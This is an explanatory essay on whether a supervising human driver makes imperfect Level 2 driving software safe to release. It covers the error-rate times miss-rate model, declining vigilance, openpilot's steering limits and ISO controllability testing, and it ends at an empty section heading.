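# Human supervision as a safety argument for releasing driving software

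## The claim that a watching driver makes imperfect software safe to release

A supervised driving system is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human watches the road, ready to correct it. Tesla sells one called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Mobileye, a supplier to carmakers, offers another called SuperVision, and the small American company comma.ai sells a kit that adds one to an existing car. Companies that develop driverless taxis use a similar arrangement during testing, with an employee behind the wheel. All of this software makes mistakes, some of which would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. The companies justify putting it on public roads by pointing to the person in the driver's seat.

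That person, whether a car owner or a paid employee, is the supervisor. A dangerous error is something the software does or fails to do that would lead to a crash if nobody corrected it, such as steering towards a barrier or failing to brake for a stop sign.

The strongest version of the claim is that people on the road care how often cars crash, and a software error does harm only if the supervisor fails to correct it. On this view, an attentive adult who can immediately take over the steering and brakes will correct most errors in time. The software can therefore err far more often than anyone would accept from a car with an empty driver's seat, as long as the supervisor misses few enough errors that crashes remain rare.

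Tesla makes a version of this claim in *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence it assembled to win European approval. It argues that the safety of its system "is not contingent on flawless performance" but comes from several layers: the driver's ability to take over, cameras and sensors that check whether the driver is attentive, limits on the system, driver education and on-screen warnings. In Tesla's view, anyone who judges the system only by how well the software carries out manoeuvres misunderstands its design. The company describes its technology as augmenting human oversight, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved the system, likewise calls it a supplement to the driver.

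### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The usual vocabulary for dividing the work between human and software comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The levels are based on separate parts of driving. One part is moving the car by steering, braking and accelerating. Another is watching the road, which means detecting, recognising and responding to vehicles, people and signals. A third part, the fallback, begins when the software fails or reaches the limits of the conditions its maker designed it for.

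| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking and accelerating | Software | Software | Software |
| Watching the road and responding | Human, with limited help from the software | Software | Software |
| Fallback | Human, immediately | Human, after a request from the software | Software, which brings the car to a stable stop |
| Role of the person in the driver's seat | Driver, who supervises throughout | Stand-in, who need not supervise but must be able to answer a request | Passenger |

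According to the plain-language chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a Level 2 driver is still driving, even with "feet off the pedals". At Level 3, the software takes over the duty to watch. When a Level 3 system can no longer handle the driving, it must ask the human to take over early enough for them to respond properly, and SAE expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without human help, even if the person in the seat is asleep.

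This scheme does not require a Level 2 system to warn the driver of its own errors, partly because noticing them is the driver's job. The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the supervisor is supposed to notice the problem and jump in. SAE International expects a driver using even simple adaptive cruise control to monitor both the road and the system, and not to wait for an alert.

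The other, technical reason is that a Level 2 system cannot detect or respond to everything that happens on the road. Software that has failed to recognise a stop sign has no basis for sounding an alarm about it, because its model of the road contains no stop sign. An error that the system neither detects nor warns of is called a silent failure.

SAE's definition of a system failure excludes many such errors. It covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera, but not temporary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 system. A car that runs the stop sign may therefore be working as its level permits. Even when the software detects a fault, the driver may get no advance warning. In one of SAE's examples, a steering feature loses a camera, displays a message and switches itself off at the same moment, so the driver has to steer immediately. comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot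 Safety Model* calls doing nothing "always a safe option" at Level 2, but this is true only while the driver is ready to act.

The Level 2 driver must also decide whether the road and weather suit the system. SAE requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to enforce their own limits, but does not require this of Level 2 systems.

A manufacturer assigns its system an SAE level according to what it intends the human to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level from outside. Tesla's system handles junctions, roundabouts and traffic lights, but it is still Level 2 because Tesla leaves the watching to the driver. The level also does not depend on how the driver behaves. Someone who neglects the road with cruise control engaged still has the role of driver in SAE's terms. The standard therefore defines who ought to catch a dangerous error, but the claim that a watching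 driver makes imperfect software safe to release depends on how often that person does catch it, which is a question of fact.

### Owners and employees

The claim applies to two kinds of supervisor. Owners supervise their own cars on their own journeys, whenever they choose to switch the system on. Companies pay and train safety drivers to watch vehicles under test.

A Level 2 car and a test vehicle for Level 4 software can look identical from the pavement. Koopman notes that in both cases a person watches the automation and is supposed to intervene when something goes wrong, and that the difference is mainly in what the manufacturer intends. SAE International also goes by intent, so a test vehicle that its developer intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4, even though a person has to supervise it during testing. That developer plans to remove the supervision once the software can manage alone,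 whereas the buyer of a Level 2 car has to supervise it for as long as he or she uses the system.

The company also has much less influence over owners than over safety drivers. It can select safety drivers, train them, set the length of their shifts and dismiss those who look at their phones. It can influence owners only through instructions, warnings and whatever monitoring it builds into the car.

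Owners can supervise far more driving than a developer's own staff can. Tesla, which uses both, reports more than 793,000 miles driven by its engineering fleet in eight European countries and more than 6.5 billion miles driven by owners worldwide, about 8,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out Tesla's test driving on other continents, but it gives some idea of why a developer would want its customers to do the supervising.

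### Why developers rely on supervision

Supervision lets a company release software long before it is reliable enough to drive alone. Mobileye calculated a rough benchmark for driving alone in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million crashes with injuries, or about one every 530,000 miles. At an assumed average speed of 10 miles per hour, that is roughly 50,000 hours of driving between injury crashes. That speed is low, and at 30 miles per hour the result would be about 18,000 hours.

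Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) gives 5 to 10 hours between failures for Tesla's initial approach. This is a competitor's account, and a failure is much milder than an injury crash, so dividing one figure by the other would be misleading. But if only one failure in a hundred would have injured someone without a correction, the software alone would cause an injury every 500 to 1,000 hours. That is well short of either version of the yardstick, and the supervisor would have to make up the difference.

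Responsibility for a crash shifts to the driver when the driver is the one watching the road. Mobileye's chief executive told Carrier Management (2024) that a company that lets the driver work on a smartphone cannot hold the driver responsible for an accident, so its system must go much longer between failures than human statistics would suggest. A company that keeps the driver watching avoids that requirement, at least for now. Koopman adds that people often presume the supervisor is responsible for a crash even when the automation was steering.

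Developers have split over whether to take this route. Nextgov's *Two Big Questions for Elon Musk* (2016) contrasted Google, which set out to build a car that needs no human driver, with Tesla, which started with a car that needs one and planned to add features until it did not. Google's project became Waymo, which sought high reliability in a few places first, while Tesla sought to cover many places first and accepted lower reliability, an approach that is possible only with a human supervisor. Mobileye also markets its "hands off but eyes on" product as a bridge from driver assistance to fully autonomous vehicles.

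The cars produce data while they are on the road. In Tesla's 2016 master plan, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that he expected regulators around the world to require something like 6 billion miles of driving before they approved true self-driving. The fleet was then covering just over 3 million miles a day, so reaching 6 billion would have taken about five and a half years at that pace. Owners have since driven more than 6 billion miles with the supervised system. Moravy (2026), in *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, told a United States Senate committee on behalf of Tesla that data from supervised driving is the foundation for training the software in the company's driverless taxis.

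Revenue and training data are both motives for releasing supervised driving software. The comma.ai kit, which cost $999 plus a subscription when VentureBeat (2020) described it, provided both. Its buyers also did test driving for the company. By default, the kit uploaded driving data to the company in real time for use in training, and owners could annotate their disengagements, the events in which the driver took control back from the software, to help improve it.

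A low collision rate under supervision does not show how safe the software would be without a driver. Moravy also told the senators that Tesla cars under supervision travel about seven times as far between major collisions as the American average, and that fully autonomous vehicles would only improve on this. The second claim does not follow from the first, because human drivers were correcting the software throughout those miles. Tesla's European evidence lists their ability to take over as one cause of the low collision rate. Without a driver, any error the driver would have caught could cause a crash, unless the software no longer makes it.

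### Whether human and machine together are safer than either

Defenders of early release argue that supervision makes bad software tolerable. They also argue that a human and a machine together may err less than either would alone, so waiting for perfect software would lead to avoidable deaths. Musk wrote in 2016 that the most important reason to release partial autonomy was that, when drivers used it correctly, it was already significantly safer than a person driving without it. He concluded that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or legal liability.

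The basic idea is sound, because people and software tend to fail in different ways. Software does not get drowsy or read text messages, and Moravy cites 3,908 deaths in American crashes involving distracted or drowsy drivers in 2023. A person may quickly understand an odd scene that the software misreads. If each catches what the other misses, the two together should be safer than either alone.

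Supervised software should be compared with the buyer driving the car personally, because that is the buyer's real alternative. The supervised car is safer than an unassisted driver only if the software prevents more crashes than it causes through errors the supervisor misses. Showing that supervised software is safer than the same software alone proves little, because that requires only that the driver's interventions prevent more crashes than they cause.

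Tesla says that a watching driver makes imperfect software safe to release. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the company tells customers that cars have fewer collisions with the system engaged. Its European evidence puts major collisions 40 to 69 per cent below those of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla cautions that these figures are observational. Drivers choose when to engage the system, and the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day.

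Two problems weaken the argument from "two are better than one" to "release the software". First, a human and a machine can work together without the human becoming a supervisor. Automatic emergency braking intervenes briefly when a collision threatens and otherwise leaves the person driving, so it provides some of the benefit of the pairing without requiring anyone to watch software drive. Second, the argument depends on supervisors being as alert and practised as they would be at the wheel. Musk's phrase "when used correctly" rests on the same assumption, which he evidently did not take for granted. According to International Business Times' *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta*, he said that Tesla labelled its earlier system "beta" partly to reduce complacency among drivers, and would keep the label until the system was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle.

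The claim therefore holds only if a dangerous error leaves enough time for a correction. The supervisor must also be paying attention when the error occurs, recognise it as an error, and take the correct action. The following sections express the claim as a calculation, examine these conditions in order, and then cover ways of enforcing attention.

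## The argument as a calculation: error rate times miss rate

Whether a watching driver makes imperfect software safe enough depends on two rates. One is how often the software makes a dangerous error. The other is the miss rate, the share of dangerous errors that the supervisor fails to correct before harm follows. Multiplying them gives the harm:

**harmful events per km = dangerous errors per km × miss rate**

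If the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km and the supervisor misses one in 100, a harmful event occurs every 100,000 km. A developer can reduce this risk by improving the software or the supervision, and in this calculation halving either the error rate or the miss rate halves the rate of harmful events.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this calculation to cars under test. They treat the supervisor and the vehicle as one system, whose total failure rate includes the software's error rate multiplied by the supervisor's miss rate. The total also includes crashes in which other road users hit the car, and crashes the supervisor may cause by intervening when the software was driving correctly.

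Strictly, each kind of error has its own miss rate, and the total harm is the sum of each error rate times its miss rate. In a hypothetical example from Koopman, if a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its supervisor will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. The same supervisor may still be watching closely at motorway exits, where the car often makes mistakes.

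### What makes up the miss rate

The conditions listed at the end of the previous section can be turned into shares of the miss rate. Let A be the share of dangerous errors that meet an inattentive supervisor who does not look up in time, T the share of the remaining errors that leave too little time, and W the share of those still remaining that end in no action or the wrong one. Then:

**miss rate = 1 − (1 − A) × (1 − T) × (1 − W)**

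Suppose, for illustration, that A is 5 per cent, T is 2 per cent and W is 1 per cent. The supervisor then corrects 92.2 per cent of dangerous errors and misses 7.8 per cent, or about one in 13. A driver monitoring system that reduced A to zero would still leave a miss rate of 3 per cent. The miss rate cannot be lower than the largest of the three shares, so to miss only one error in 1,000, a supervisor needs each share to be no more than one in 1,000.

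These are shares of errors, not of time. A driver who looks away for 5 per cent of a journey will miss more than 5 per cent of the errors if the software tends to fail on roads that look easy, where people look away. If the errors cluster at busy junctions, where most drivers watch anyway, the driver will miss fewer.

The shares can also rise together. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments in which people responded to hazards in road scenes. When a warning sounded as the hazard appeared, people took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond if every trial contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds if only half did. These figures come from separate experiments, so something else may explain part of the difference, but it fits older findings that people respond more slowly to rarer events. If supervisors do the same, then as errors become rarer, even those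 who are watching will more often respond too late.

### Koopman and Osyk's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For road tests, Koopman and Osyk require a safety case to establish three conditions:

1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor manages the failure adequately.
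3. The software's failure profile, meaning the kinds of failure and how often they occur, is compatible with effective human supervision.

A developer cannot meet all of these by hiring and training good safety drivers. If the software sometimes swerves into oncoming traffic faster than anyone can steer back, the failure profile is unacceptable no matter who is driving. Koopman and Osyk wrote for test programmes, but they suggest a similar analysis for highly capable production cars that still need a driver.

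The failure profile also matters because the two rates in the formula are not independent. How well people supervise depends on how often the software fails, and Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision becomes harder as the software matures. They divide the range into five regions. A later section covers the experiments on declining attention.

| How often the software fails | What the supervisor experiences | Main concern |
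|---|---|---|
| Frequently and dangerously | The car tries to leave the road every few seconds | The developer should stop the test and fix the software |
| Moderately often | Another failure is likely within seconds or minutes, which encourages attention | Choosing and carrying out the right response, and eventual fatigue |
| Infrequently | Long periods of good driving, then a failure | Loss of focus, leading to a late or wrong response |
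| Very infrequently, and the software detects most of its own failures | An occasional prompt to take over | Whether the prompt comes early enough |
| Essentially never | Nothing to correct, unless the developer has overestimated the software | Nobody can easily tell how well the supervisor would respond |

The miss rate probably rises all the way down the table, but the middle row is the most dangerous. When failures are moderately frequent, the supervisor has many to deal with but is ready for them. When the software essentially never fails, the supervisor may be of little use but is hardly ever needed. When failures are infrequent, they still happen often enough to cause a substantial number of crashes, and the supervisor has already stopped expecting them. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision".

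They illustrate it with two hypothetical curves, one for supervisors who cope relatively well as failures become rarer and one for supervisors who cope relatively badly. On the worse curve, the combined system is for a while less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. The curves show how such a valley could arise, but they are not evidence of where it lies, how deep it is or whether a particular car has one.

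Koopman and Osyk consider it a dangerous mistake to relax supervision as the software improves. They think a test programme probably needs stricter checks on attention, and continual training, as its software goes from immature to moderately mature. The need diminishes only when the software alone is nearly as safe as a human driver.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reach a similar view from the statistics of reliability. They expect better software to make drivers less able to intervene, because drivers become less aware of the situation and trust the car more. They add that a supervisor's chance of success depends on which failures remain, so it can fall even if the supervisor is no less skilled.

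A hypothetical driving system makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres. Ninety develop slowly, and the supervisor misses 1 per cent of those. Ten are sudden, and the supervisor misses half. The missed errors cause 5.9 harmful events per million kilometres. If the developer then eliminates all the slow errors, the software makes only a tenth as many dangerous errors, but harmful events fall by just 15 per cent, to 5. The overall miss rate rises from 5.9 to 50 per cent, even though the supervisor has not changed.

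### When better software causes more harm

In the next example, whose numbers are also invented, software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km, or 1,000 per million kilometres, and an alert supervisor misses one in 1,000 of them. The result is one harmful event per million kilometres. The developer then makes the software ten times better, so that it makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres. The supervisor, who now sees an error only every 10,000 km, relaxes and misses one in 50. The result is two harmful events per million kilometres, twice as many as before the improvement.

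| | Dangerous errors per million km | Miss rate | Errors corrected per million km | Harmful events per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| Software ten times better | 100 | 1 in 50 | 98 | 2 |

In general, an improvement reduces harm only if errors fall by a larger factor than misses rise:

**old error rate ÷ new error rate > new miss rate ÷ old miss rate**

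Here the error rate fell by a factor of 10 while the miss rate rose by a factor of 20, so the harm doubled. If the supervisor had gone from missing one error in 1,000 to missing one in 200, the miss rate would have risen fivefold and the harm would have halved. Supervisors getting worse as software improves is therefore enough to increase harm only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

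That can't continue indefinitely, because a supervisor can't miss more than all of the errors. A supervisor who misses one in 50 can become at most 50 times worse, so software that improves by more than a factor of 50 is certain to reduce harm. The better the supervisor is at the start, the larger the improvement needed for that guarantee. For one who misses one in 1,000, it is more than a factor of 1,000. Software that makes one dangerous error every 10 million km causes at most one harmful event in that distance, even if the supervisor is asleep.

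The example probably assumes too low a miss rate for the original software. At an average of 50 km/h, 1,000 km takes 20 hours. Koopman and Osyk describe the region of good attention as one where a failure is likely within seconds or minutes, so software that makes one dangerous error in 20 hours could already be in the valley. Smaller faults, such as braking too hard or hesitating at a green light, might keep the supervisor alert between dangerous errors. If so, a developer who fixes those smaller faults first could raise the miss rate without reducing the number of dangerous errors.

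A developer that judged progress by disengagements would not notice the deterioration. In the example, the supervisor's corrections drop from 999 to 98 per million kilometres, which looks like a tenfold gain in safety. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading disengagement rates this way. Drivers sometimes disengage needlessly, because they lack confidence in the car or find the ride uncomfortable, and some dangerous situations produce no disengagement because neither the driver nor the software notices them. Zhao and colleagues also worry that treating the rate as a measure of safety gives companies an incentive to improve the rate rather than safety.

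Not every update is an improvement, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and a statistical forecast based on past progress will not reflect a bad one until failures start to occur. Supervisors are in much the same position. Suppose the next update in the example brings back the old rate of 1,000 dangerous errors per million kilometres. The supervisor still misses one in 50 errors until they learn to distrust the car again, so the car causes 20 harmful events per million kilometres, twenty times as many as the original software did at the same error rate.

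### The miss rate needed to match a human driver

The formula can also be solved for the miss rate. Dividing the crash rate of human drivers by the software's rate of dangerous errors gives the highest miss rate at which the supervised car crashes no more often than they do.

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the American road safety agency, puts police-reported crashes at 6,180,241 over 3,294 billion miles of driving. That is one crash every 533,000 miles (858,000 km), or about 1.17 per million kilometres. Of these crashes, 1,712,997 injured or killed someone, which is one every 3.1 million km.

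These figures correct the Mobileye benchmark in the previous section, which counted about 6 million injury crashes a year. That is close to the total for all police-reported crashes, including those that only damaged property. Injury crashes are about 3.6 times rarer, so software must improve more than Mobileye's calculation implied before it can drive alone.

| Software makes one dangerous error every | Highest miss rate that matches human drivers, all police-reported crashes | Highest miss rate that matches human drivers, crashes with injury or death |
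|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 1,000 km | 1 in 860 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 10,000 km | 1 in 86 | 1 in 310 |
| 100,000 km | 1 in 9 | 1 in 31 |
| 1,000,000 km | No correction needed | 1 in 3 |

In the right-hand column, a dangerous error is one that would injure or kill someone if nobody corrected it. Most software will make fewer of these than of errors that would only dent a bumper, so the same car belongs in a lower row for this column.

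In the invented example, the car would match the average driver's safety if the supervisor missed one in 860 of the original software's errors. The supervisor missed one in 1,000, so the car was slightly safer than the average driver. With the improved software, the supervisor could miss one in 86 but missed one in 50, so the car crashed about 70 per cent more often than the average driver.

The upper rows look more demanding once the miss rate is split into its causes. At one dangerous error every 1,000 km, the supervisor can miss at most 0.12 per cent of errors. If 0.12 per cent of errors coincided with a glance at a phone, those misses alone would reach the limit, even if the supervisor had time to react to every other error and reacted correctly.

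The required miss rate also depends on what counts as a crash. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, roughly twice the police-reported number. On that count, software that makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km could match human drivers with a miss rate of about one in 400. This target is easier to meet only because it includes minor bumps, so a fair comparison would also have to count the supervised car's minor bumps.

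It is also easy to choose the wrong crash rate for comparison, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The Council's summary of NHTSA data lists 10,945,000 vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2024, so the average vehicle is in one about every 484,000 km. That is the right rate for a company that counts every crash its cars are in, including those in which someone else hits them. For crashes that the software causes, the rate of one per 858,000 km is a closer match, on the rough assumption that each crash has one vehicle at fault.

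Matching the average is a low standard for many buyers. The average includes drunk drivers, and NHTSA attributes 30 per cent of road deaths in 2024 to crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. A sober, careful person has a lower crash rate than the average, and a supervised car would need a lower miss rate than the table gives to match it.

### Testing the model

The formula is true by definition as long as both rates refer to the same errors, but the claims about how the two rates are related could be wrong.

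Finding that supervisors miss the same share of errors with much better software, under similar monitoring and with a similar mix of errors, would refute the claim that supervision deteriorates as failures become rarer. Even if supervision does deteriorate, there would be no valley if the miss rate rose by a smaller factor than the error rate fell at each stage of development. Every improvement would then reduce harm, and the case for releasing software early and improving it on the road would be stronger than Koopman and Osyk suggest.

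No known study since 2019 has measured supervisors' miss rate across a wide range of software error rates. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) repeats that human ability varies non-linearly with the failure rate, but cites earlier work for it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study, noted a lack of even basic data on how drivers react when a partially automated system reaches its limits, especially in bends and when the car brakes for no reason. The closest real-road evidence is the records of paid safety drivers, which a later section covers.

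Rare errors are hard to study in a laboratory. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* measured how people steered after failures that would take the car off the road at different speeds. Reliable estimates required many repetitions, which, according to the paper, can make participants highly practised at particular failures. An experiment with enough failures to count the misses makes failures common, but the miss rate that matters is the one when failures are rare.

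Fleets cover far more distance than laboratory studies. With one dangerous error every 10,000 km and a miss rate of one in 50, it takes about 10 million km to observe 20 misses, and Tesla owners have supervised the software for about a thousand times that distance. Tesla can count the crashes that its software caused. To calculate the miss rate, it must also work out how many driver interventions prevented a crash, which means reconstructing what the car would have done if the driver had not touched the controls. It would then have to repeat this for successive versions of the software.

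The closest laboratory evidence concerns road hazards, not software errors. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five experiments in which licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard requiring an immediate response. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50 per cent of clips in one session and 4 per cent in the other. Drivers missed a larger share of hazards when they were rare. Even among the most dangerous quarter of the clips, the miss rate at least doubled. The effect was smaller when drivers got no feedback after each clip.

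This result supports the claim that people miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare, but it does not show a valley, where total misses rise as hazards become rarer. Hazards became 12.5 times rarer and the miss rate roughly doubled, so the number of missed hazards fell to about a sixth of what it had been. It would have risen only if the miss rate had increased more than 12.5-fold.

That result is weak evidence about a supervisor who waits weeks for a dangerous error. Even at 4 per cent, a hazard appeared once in 25 clips, and the drivers had to answer after every clip, so their attention had no chance to drift over a long journey. The effect may also be stronger when hazards are rarer still, since *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that it tends to grow at more extreme low frequencies.

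It may be possible to make real errors rarer without making supervisors expect fewer of them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in one trial in ten. When the researchers added trials with known targets and told the students afterwards where the target was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Further experiments suggested that the added trials helped by making targets seem more common, and helped only with targets that closely resembled the inserted ones. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage.

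A car that occasionally simulated an error might likewise keep its supervisor alert while the real error rate fell. The simulated errors would have to resemble real ones without creating a new danger on the road. Making them realistic is hard with mature software, because developers fix the errors they know about and those that remain are often ones nobody anticipated.

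## Limits on steering and braking that give the driver time

A developer can make errors easier to correct by limiting how hard the software may steer, accelerate and brake. However badly the software misjudges the road, the car then leaves its course slowly enough for an attentive driver to bring it back. These limits reduce T, the share of errors that leave too little time for the driver to respond. comma.ai relies on this idea more openly than any larger company. Its kit runs openpilot, software that had about 20,000 users in July 2025, according to the company's release notes, *openpilot 0.10*.

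### How openpilot restrains its own software

comma.ai sets out three principles in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. The driver must always be paying attention, the driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. The company's current documentation, *Safety*, calls the driver's alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" and treats the other two principles as design requirements.

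A small separate processor, the panda, enforces both requirements. The main device runs a neural network that uses camera images to compute where the car should go. The device's commands reach the car's internal network only through the panda, which tracks whether to let them through in a variable called "controls_allowed". The panda starts letting commands through when the driver turns cruise control on and stops immediately when the driver presses the brake or the cancel button.

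The third principle is harder to meet because the power steering motor can turn the wheel with more force than a driver can resist. comma.ai therefore uses only the steering commands that carmakers provide for driver assistance, which come with the carmaker's own limits. The panda adds further limits, which comma.ai wrote after injection testing, in which engineers send faulty commands to see what the car does.

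comma.ai concludes from this that none of openpilot's functional safety, meaning protection against harm from malfunctions, depends on the neural network. The argument has force because nobody can test a neural network on every scene it will process, but an engineer can check a short program that compares each command with a fixed limit, and the limit holds even if the network produces nonsense. comma.ai therefore invites owners to experiment with the driving model, but it bans modified versions of the software from its servers if they weaken the panda's checks or the driver monitoring.

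The panda's limits on steering and braking give the driver time to react, but this helps only if the driver is watching the road, which is why the ban on weakening driver monitoring matters. The panda's checks do not include the camera-based monitoring that encourages drivers to watch, and comma.ai warns in *Limitations* that this monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver.

### Limits in the standards

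comma.ai takes its figures from two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The one for steering is ISO 11270, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Lane keeping assistance systems (LKAS)* (2014). It limits two quantities:

- Lateral acceleration, which is how quickly the car gains sideways speed, must not exceed 3 m/s². That is a little under a third of the acceleration of a falling object.
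- Lateral jerk, which is how quickly that acceleration builds up, should not exceed 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second.

The first limit is a requirement and the second only a recommendation. ISO also requires that the driver can override the system at any time by turning the wheel, and that a lane keeping action never slows the car at more than 3 m/s².

ISO wrote these limits for systems that do less than openpilot. The standard covers systems that help a driver stay in lane on highways, and requires them to work between 72 and 108 km/h. In its plan for a revised edition, ISO distinguishes lane keeping assistance, which supports manual driving, from automation that steers continuously, as openpilot does.

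For acceleration and braking, comma.ai refers to ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018). This standard for cruise control that follows the car in front sets a minimum following gap of 0.8 seconds and limits how hard the system may accelerate and brake. comma.ai's own limits for openpilot in 2018 were 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. The braking limit is less than half of the about 8 m/s² a car can reach when braking hard on a dry road.

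European regulators have made similar limits law. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems and comes from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries. For passenger cars, it limits lateral acceleration to the same 3 m/s² when the system is keeping the car in its lane, and it makes the 5 m/s³ limit on jerk mandatory.

The regulation also contains a general requirement of controllability. UNECE defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided when a hazardous condition occurs. The system's control actions must remain controllable for the driver, even when they result from a failure or from the system switching off, and the manufacturer must allow for the driver's reaction time "as relevant to the situation". UNECE gives no figure for that time. The manufacturer explains to the approval authority how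 it achieves controllability, for example by limiting steering output or monitoring the driver, and the authority assesses the explanation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists amendments proposed in April 2026, so the wording may change.

### How far the car moves before the driver can correct it

Suppose the software suddenly steers to one side on a straight road, as hard as the limits allow. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate a, the time it takes to move a distance d off course is:

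**t = √(2d ÷ a)**

At a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², the car is 1 m off course after about 0.8 seconds. The limit on jerk gives the driver slightly longer, because the acceleration takes time to build up. At a steady 5 m/s³, the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s², and the car moves only 18 cm sideways in that time. It covers the other 82 cm in the next half second.

| How the sideways acceleration builds up | Time until the car is 1 m off course |
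|---|---|
| 3 m/s² from the first instant | 0.8 s |
| As abruptly as the half-second average permits | 0.9 s |
| At a steady 5 m/s³ up to 3 m/s² | 1.1 s |

comma.ai states a figure of 0.9 seconds in *Safety*. The middle row suggests where it may come from. An average of 5 m/s³ over half a second lets the acceleration change by 2.5 m/s² in that half second, even if the whole change comes at once. A car that jumps to 2.5 m/s² immediately and to 3 m/s² half a second later is 1 m off course after 0.88 seconds.

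The driver has less time than this to respond, because the car is already moving sideways when the correction begins. In the top row of the table, it is moving sideways at about 2.4 m/s by the time it is 1 m off course. If the driver then steers back as hard as the software steered away, the car drifts another metre before the sideways movement stops. To keep the total drift within 1 m, the driver has to start steering back within about 0.6 seconds, or 0.9 seconds with the gentlest build-up.

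Whether a 1 m excursion is dangerous depends on the road. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm on each side, so a 1 m excursion puts its wheels over the line. If an empty hard shoulder 2.5 m wide lies beyond the line, the driver can wait 1.0 to 1.3 seconds. If a lorry is in the next lane, the driver has to respond sooner than in any of these examples.

These are worst cases, and many steering errors will be milder. At 1 m/s², the car takes 1.4 seconds to move 1 m sideways. Even so, the limits help only a driver who responds within about a second of the car starting to move sideways.

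### What a test of controllability proves

Engineers relied on drivers to cope with faults long before supervised driving systems existed. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, includes a method for rating how well drivers can cope, and comma.ai says it follows the standard's guidelines. For each malfunction, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how controllable it is for the driver. Together, these ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must design against the malfunction.

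| Class | Description | Share of drivers who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99 per cent |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90 per cent |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90 per cent |

The controllability ratings assume a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and takes due care. A better rating lowers the requirements for the electronics, so a manufacturer benefits from showing that drivers can cope.

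To support a controllability rating, engineers can cause the fault while ordinary people drive on a test track or in a simulator, and check whether each driver meets a criterion set in advance, such as staying in lane. Under ISO 26262, 20 successes in 20 valid trials are adequate support for class C2.

If all 20 drivers in a test control the fault, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that at least 86 per cent of drivers can. If only 86 per cent could, a group of 20 would all succeed about 5 per cent of the time. Up to one driver in seven might therefore fail. If one of the 20 fails, the 86 per cent drops to 78. Even 20 successes do not establish the 90 per cent that defines C2, which would take 29 successes without a failure. Class C1 would take 299, and ISO 26262 acknowledges that testing for it may not be feasible.

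A miss rate of one in seven is tolerable only for very rare faults. Based on the police-reported crash rate from the previous section, a supervised car with that miss rate would match human drivers only if its software made a dangerous error no more than once every 119,000 km or so. Even if drivers handled 99 per cent of errors, the level needed for C1, the errors would have to be at least 8,600 km apart.

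ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a steering motor that jams, which manufacturers work to make extremely rare. Level 2 systems also make mistakes when every component works, and may do so far more often. A controllability class that is good enough for a rare electrical fault may therefore be far too weak for a common misjudgement. In *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) argues that greater automation challenges the idea that human control is the main protection against hazards, and that engineers need to re-examine controllability when human and machine share the driving.

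### Steering errors on a real highway

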